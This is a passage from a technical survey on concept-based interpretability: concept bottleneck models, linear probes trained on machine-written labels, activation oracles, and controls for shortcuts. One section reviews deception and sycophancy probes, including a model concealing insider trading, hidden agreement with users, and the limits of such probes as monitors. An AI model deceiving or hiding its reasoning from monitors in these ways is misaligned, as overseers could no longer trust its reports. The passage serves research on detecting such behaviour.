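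The developer should then look at the inputs whose outputs *g* did not recover. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling more concepts when completeness is too low, and these inputs are the natural place to find them. If most of the 15 unexplained payments involve an unusual delivery route, an analyst can add that feature to the list of concepts. For borderline decisions, comparing the model's raw scores with the recovered ones is better than checking only the top class.

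When a CBM's final classifier receives only the concept scores, the full list of concepts is complete by construction, so *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a few concepts are enough. It ranks the concepts by how much masking each one changes the score of the true class. Starting with every concept masked, it restores them in that order and tracks how quickly accuracy recovers, then does the reverse by removing them. If two CBMs are equally accurate, one that needs three concepts to reach that accuracy does better on this test than one that needs 40. *CBM-Bench* reports the result alongside measures of leakage and of whether concepts respond to the right part of the image, because Alshami and colleagues found that no single measure was sufficient.

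### Completeness and correctness together

Completeness, like the faithfulness tests that need no concept labels, does not depend on whether the concepts are named correctly. For example, if a network identifies harbour scenes by their water, a "boat" score that responds only to water can be enough to recover all of the network's outputs.

Leakage makes this worse, because completeness rises when a concept score contains extra information about the output. A developer can detect leakage by comparing predicted labels with gold ones. Suppose a developer has 200 audited target photographs, half of which the network classifies as harbours. The predicted "boat" labels recover 95% of the network's outputs, but the gold "boat" labels recover only 70%. With chance at 50%, completeness is 0.90 with the predicted labels and 0.40 with the gold ones. The concept predictor must be picking up something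 about harbours other than boats. With one yes-or-no concept, Feng and colleagues' formula gives both figures without training, so a small audit is enough to detect a difference this large.

If the predictor gives graded scores, some of the difference may be legitimate detail. The developer can threshold the scores first and see how much of the difference remains.

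## Concept explanations for language models trained on machine-written labels

A language model can label texts much as it labels images, but it can also write them. A developer who needs thousands of examples of envy can prompt GPT-4o to write them and use the instruction for each text as its label. Developers can use such data to train classifiers that compute their output from concepts, probes that detect a concept in a language model's activations, and models that describe another model's activations in words. The target inputs are usually texts by people or real conversations, which may differ from the training examples in much more than the concept.

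### Text classifiers with a concept bottleneck

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), Tan, Cheng and colleagues built CBMs for restaurant and film reviews. For restaurants, they started with the four aspects that people had labelled in CEBaB, such as food and service. ChatGPT then proposed further concepts, such as price and waiting time, and labelled the reviews for them.

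To limit the harm from wrong labels, they train on blends of two reviews. If the first review is labelled 1 for "good price" and the second is labelled 0, a blend of 70% of the first review's vector and 30% of the second's gets the label 0.7. Blending reduces the influence of each label. This should help with scattered mistakes, but not with systematic ones, because a blend of two reviews with the same error still has that error.

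*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no human concept labels. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a sentence encoder scores every training text against every concept by cosine similarity. An automatic correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept was listed for a class other than the text's own. The language model learns to predict the corrected scores, and a sparse linear classifier computes the class from the predicted scores.

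The correction removes some obvious errors but creates others. Suppose a news article about a football club's debts has the class "sport". Because "company finances" is on the list for business news, the article's score for that concept becomes zero, even though finances are its main subject. The class can also be inferred from the corrected labels, as it could from the bird labels in De Santis and colleagues' test with nonsense phrases. The good accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifiers is therefore weak evidence that their concepts are correct.

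Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. A few concepts cannot determine the next word, so this model adds unnamed units, and training discourages these units from carrying information about the concepts. The named concepts can help users steer the text, but they cannot fully explain it because the unnamed units also affect it.

### Probes trained on matched pairs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each token at every layer. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations, like the one that produces a CAV. Its training data must include texts with and without the concept, and the probe can also learn to detect any other difference between the two groups.

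Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to remove such differences for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used GPT-4o throughout:

1. They took passages of one to three sentences from old English books and had GPT-4o discard unsuitable ones, which left 30,000 templates.
2. For each template, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a text with the concept and another wrote a text without it. Both had to copy the template's sentence structure. The setting, such as sport or politics, changed every five examples.
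3. GPT-4o relabelled all the texts with a prompt that the researchers had refined until it agreed with more than 90% of at least 360 human labels.
4. They kept a pair only if its two texts received opposite labels.

One template reads, "'I want the girls to understand this,' said Miss Anstice with decision." In the version with ambition, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Quotation marks or sentence length can't reveal the label here, but word choice still can, since "aim" and "million" suggest ambition even to a reader who ignores word order.

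The results confirm that wording matters. On Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the initial word vectors, before the model had processed them in context, identified ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for a probe on the last token's activations at layer 15 and 92% at the last layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on randomised texts or labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This rules out a probe that succeeds without any useful input, but not one that relies on vocabulary, because randomisation also breaks the link between vocabulary and labels.

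They then applied the probes to running text. For each concept, they had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences linking the paragraphs. The last-token probe's average score for ambition across the stories was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere. A probe on the average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, because a few words about ambition hardly change the average of a long story. This suggests that the last-token probe does more than count words across the whole text.

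The stories are still an easy test of transfer, because a language model wrote them and the researchers kept only those in which GPT-4o's sentence labels matched the plan. An average over 50 stories can also hide many errors in individual sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that their main test set has a similar problem. It comes from the same generator and prompt as the training data, so accuracy on it may not show how well the probes handle text from other sources.

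Human checking improves the labels but does not remove shortcuts that a probe can use. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT label the words in five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to time, space, causality, character or none of these, and then checked all 5,088 labels themselves. A probe on BERT's activations was 94% accurate, compared with 47% for a probe on random vectors. Always answering "none" would have been about 70% accurate, so the comparison with random vectors makes the BERT probe look better than it is. Only 25 words had the label "causality", and 17 of them were "for" or "therefore". A probe could find most of these by recognising those two words, without representing cause and effect.

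### Expert labels on sustainability text

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) is a useful comparison because its labels came from people. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three concepts: environmental, social and governance content. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on four language models and also asked each model directly whether a sentence contained the concept.

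The table shows accuracy for one of these models, Qwen-3-8B, and for two classifiers that do not use its activations. The word-count classifier uses only which words and pairs of words a sentence contains. The fine-tuned classifiers are the best published for this data set.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B's own answer | 92.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Probe on Qwen-3-8B | 95.1% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
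| Word-count classifier | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

On a shared test set of 500 sentences, probes trained on 1,000 labels beat the models' own answers in all 12 combinations of model and concept, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Probes trained on 100 labels matched the models' own answers in eight of the 12 combinations, and probes trained on 250 did so in 11.

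Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that does not appear in the models' answers. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The probe had learned from hundreds of examples how these experts classify sentences, for instance whether a sentence about equal pay counts as governance, while the model had only a short definition. A fairer comparison would also give the model some labelled examples in its prompt.

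The study also did not test transfer to another kind of text, because the training and test sentences came from the same collection. It suggests that a developer with access to experts should try a few hundred real sentences before generating thousands of artificial ones.

### Honesty probes on realistic conversations

Honesty is harder to label than sustainability because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. Researchers therefore often create examples by instructing a model to lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on such simple examples still work when Llama-3.3-70B deceives for a reason, such as to conceal insider trading in a simulated company. The probes' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, they caught 95–99% of the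 deceptive responses.

This is strong evidence of transfer from simple examples to more complex ones, although researchers designed the insider trading scenario. False alarms would also matter in practice. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

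In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations that could lead to serious harm, a concept that is easier to recognise from the text. The probes transferred well to real-world data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversations.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when transfer fails. It compares probes trained on responses that the explained model would produce unprompted with probes trained on responses from another model or responses elicited by special instructions. Failures were largest for concepts that depend on intent, such as strategic deception, and smaller for concepts visible in the text itself, such as the use of lists. Kirch and colleagues predict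 that current deception probes may fail in real monitoring.

The signal can be weak when nobody tells the model to deceive. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected questions on which Qwen3-32B changed its answer to agree with the user but never mentioned the user's preference in its written reasoning. A probe separated these responses from ordinary ones with an AUC of only 0.77, even on its own training data, and would probably do worse on new conversations.

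Together, these results justify using a probe trained on synthetic data to select conversations for review, but not telling a user that a particular answer is honest because the probe gives it a low score.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers one question that a developer chose in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead train a language model to answer any question about the activations of another model, the target. They place an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary request and record the target model's activations. GPT writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example "What is the assistant's tone?" A copy of the target model, called the decoder, receives the activations and a question and learns to give GPT's answer.

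These labels describe the instruction, which may not match what the activations contain. If the target model ignores the instruction, the training answer is still "like a pirate". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many of the answers are hard to recover from the activations, and that training on them therefore rewards guessing.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the model, now called an activation oracle, predicts the words before or after the point where the activations were recorded. Ordinary text provides unlimited examples of that last task. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation vector *v* from the target model to the oracle's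 own activation *h*:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The added vector always has the same norm as *h*, so the oracle can process activations from different layers without adjustment, but it gets no information about how large the original activation was.

### Results on activations unlike the training data

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had learned secrets through further training. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, models had learned invented facts about 100 people, such as a favourite food. Given activations on the name alone, oracles for the three open models were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without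 oracle training.

The oracles therefore transfer to some extent, but most of these answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the oracles often answer when they should express doubt, because they were not trained to express it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured transfer more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used automatically generated descriptions to train language models to describe features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. Another model then uses each new description to predict where in a text the feature is active. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity, multiplied by 100. The last two columns of the table show results for kinds of vector absent from the training data.

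| Model that writes the descriptions | New features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the explained model | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| None: copy the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Qwen3-8B looks only slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on new features, but on whole activations it does much worse than copying the nearest training description. Testing it only on features would not have revealed this failure.

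Li, Guo and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own computations. However, a closely related model did equally well, so success may depend on having similar activations rather than on privileged access. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 12.6 on whole activations when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the smaller model's activations into its own, and 33.8 after separate training for that translation.

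An oracle that is a copy of the model may also share its peculiarities. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …* describes oracles that were trained from models that already had an unusual habit, such as a fixation on Italian food, and that rarely identified the habit.

### Answers that do not come from the activations

A decoder can produce a correct description from the wrong source. It may reconstruct the target model's input text and base its answer on that, which researchers call text inversion, or it may use its own general knowledge.

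Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that both are serious possibilities. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' data was right 64% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary model was equally accurate when given the text and no activations.

They then taught the target model facts about invented people that the decoder could not know. The decoder answered nothing correctly when both the names and the attributes were invented. When ordinary names and attributes were randomly paired, its accuracy was between 0% and 8%, and its answers were closer to what one would guess from the names than to what the target model had learned. Karvonen and colleagues' better results on a similar test suggest that more varied training helps, but their oracles would still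 be an unreliable source of facts about a model.

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which the oracle could not get the answer from the text. They gave Qwen3-32B puzzles with and without a necessary piece of information, and made the model write the same words at the point where they recorded its activations. The oracle should have reported missing information only for the incomplete puzzles, but it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information for 59% of the complete puzzles.

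In a separate test on politically sensitive questions, the oracle did as well or better without activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), therefore recommends two standard controls: using a task that cannot be solved from nearby text, and running the oracle without activations.

Bauer and colleagues think that the earlier tests were partly unfair. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, so their final answers leave out information that is present in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On a test for responses that just agree with the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar test. A bias towards "no" explains this difference only if they calculated their AUCs from the final answers instead of the probabilities.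 The two teams may also have used different models and questions.

Bauer and colleagues improved the machine-written questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a record of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but perhaps possible to answer from the activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes raised it to 0.435.

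Asking an oracle repeatedly can reduce false answers. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that appeared at least eight times, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Repetition can't expose an error that an oracle makes every time. For example, Jakkli and colleagues' oracle kept answering every sum with one of the same few numbers.

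A probe is still the better choice for a single known concept. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles that matched linear probes on narrow tasks but never clearly beat them. An oracle is more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to label, which a developer can then test with a probe.

### Style, topic and format as shortcuts

**The generator's style** is the most obvious shortcut when all positive examples come from a language model and the negatives come from people. Suppose a developer trains a "polite" probe on polite messages from GPT-4o and impolite ones from an internet forum. The control is to test all four combinations of concept and writer. The average scores might look like this:

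| | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Impolite | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The probe's score changes by 0.45 depending on who wrote the message, but by only 0.30 depending on whether the message is polite. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the average GPT-4o message as polite and the average human message as impolite. It still seems excellent on data like its training set, where the scores being compared are 0.90 and 0.15.

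Having the same model write both groups removes this problem, but the groups could still differ in style if GPT-4o writes more elaborately when asked for polite text. A developer should therefore also test on texts from a second generator and, most importantly, on human texts with gold labels.

A probe can learn the topic instead of the concept when the two usually occur together. For example, a dishonesty probe may respond to any conversation about fraud or secrets, including a truthful answer about fraud law. A word-count classifier can check for this with little compute. In Hazenoot and colleagues' data, it came within 0.3 percentage points of the Qwen-3-8B probe on governance, so vocabulary alone could explain nearly all of that result. On social content, the probe was 5.7 points better than the classifier, which is stronger evidence that it detected more than vocabulary.

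A stricter control is to leave whole topics out of the training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues' examples come from 11 settings, so a developer could train a probe on ten and test it on the eleventh. The test set should also contain texts on the usual topic without the concept, such as the answer about fraud law, and texts with the concept on an unusual topic.

**The prompt format** matters because a probe often reads only the last token. If every training text ends with "Answer:", the probe learns from activations at that word, which may not appear in a real conversation. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven ways of presenting the governance sentences to three models. Accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for probes on the average activation. They retrained the probe for every format, so a probe applied to a new format without retraining could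 do much worse.

A developer can check whether a probe depends on format by training it on several formats and testing it on one it has never seen. If the target inputs are long conversations with system instructions, the developer should also place the same test sentences inside such conversations and compare the scores. A sentence that scores 0.9 alone and 0.3 in the middle of a chat still contains the concept, so the drop is a probe error. Scoring a neutral sentence in the same position shows how much the format alone contributes to the score.
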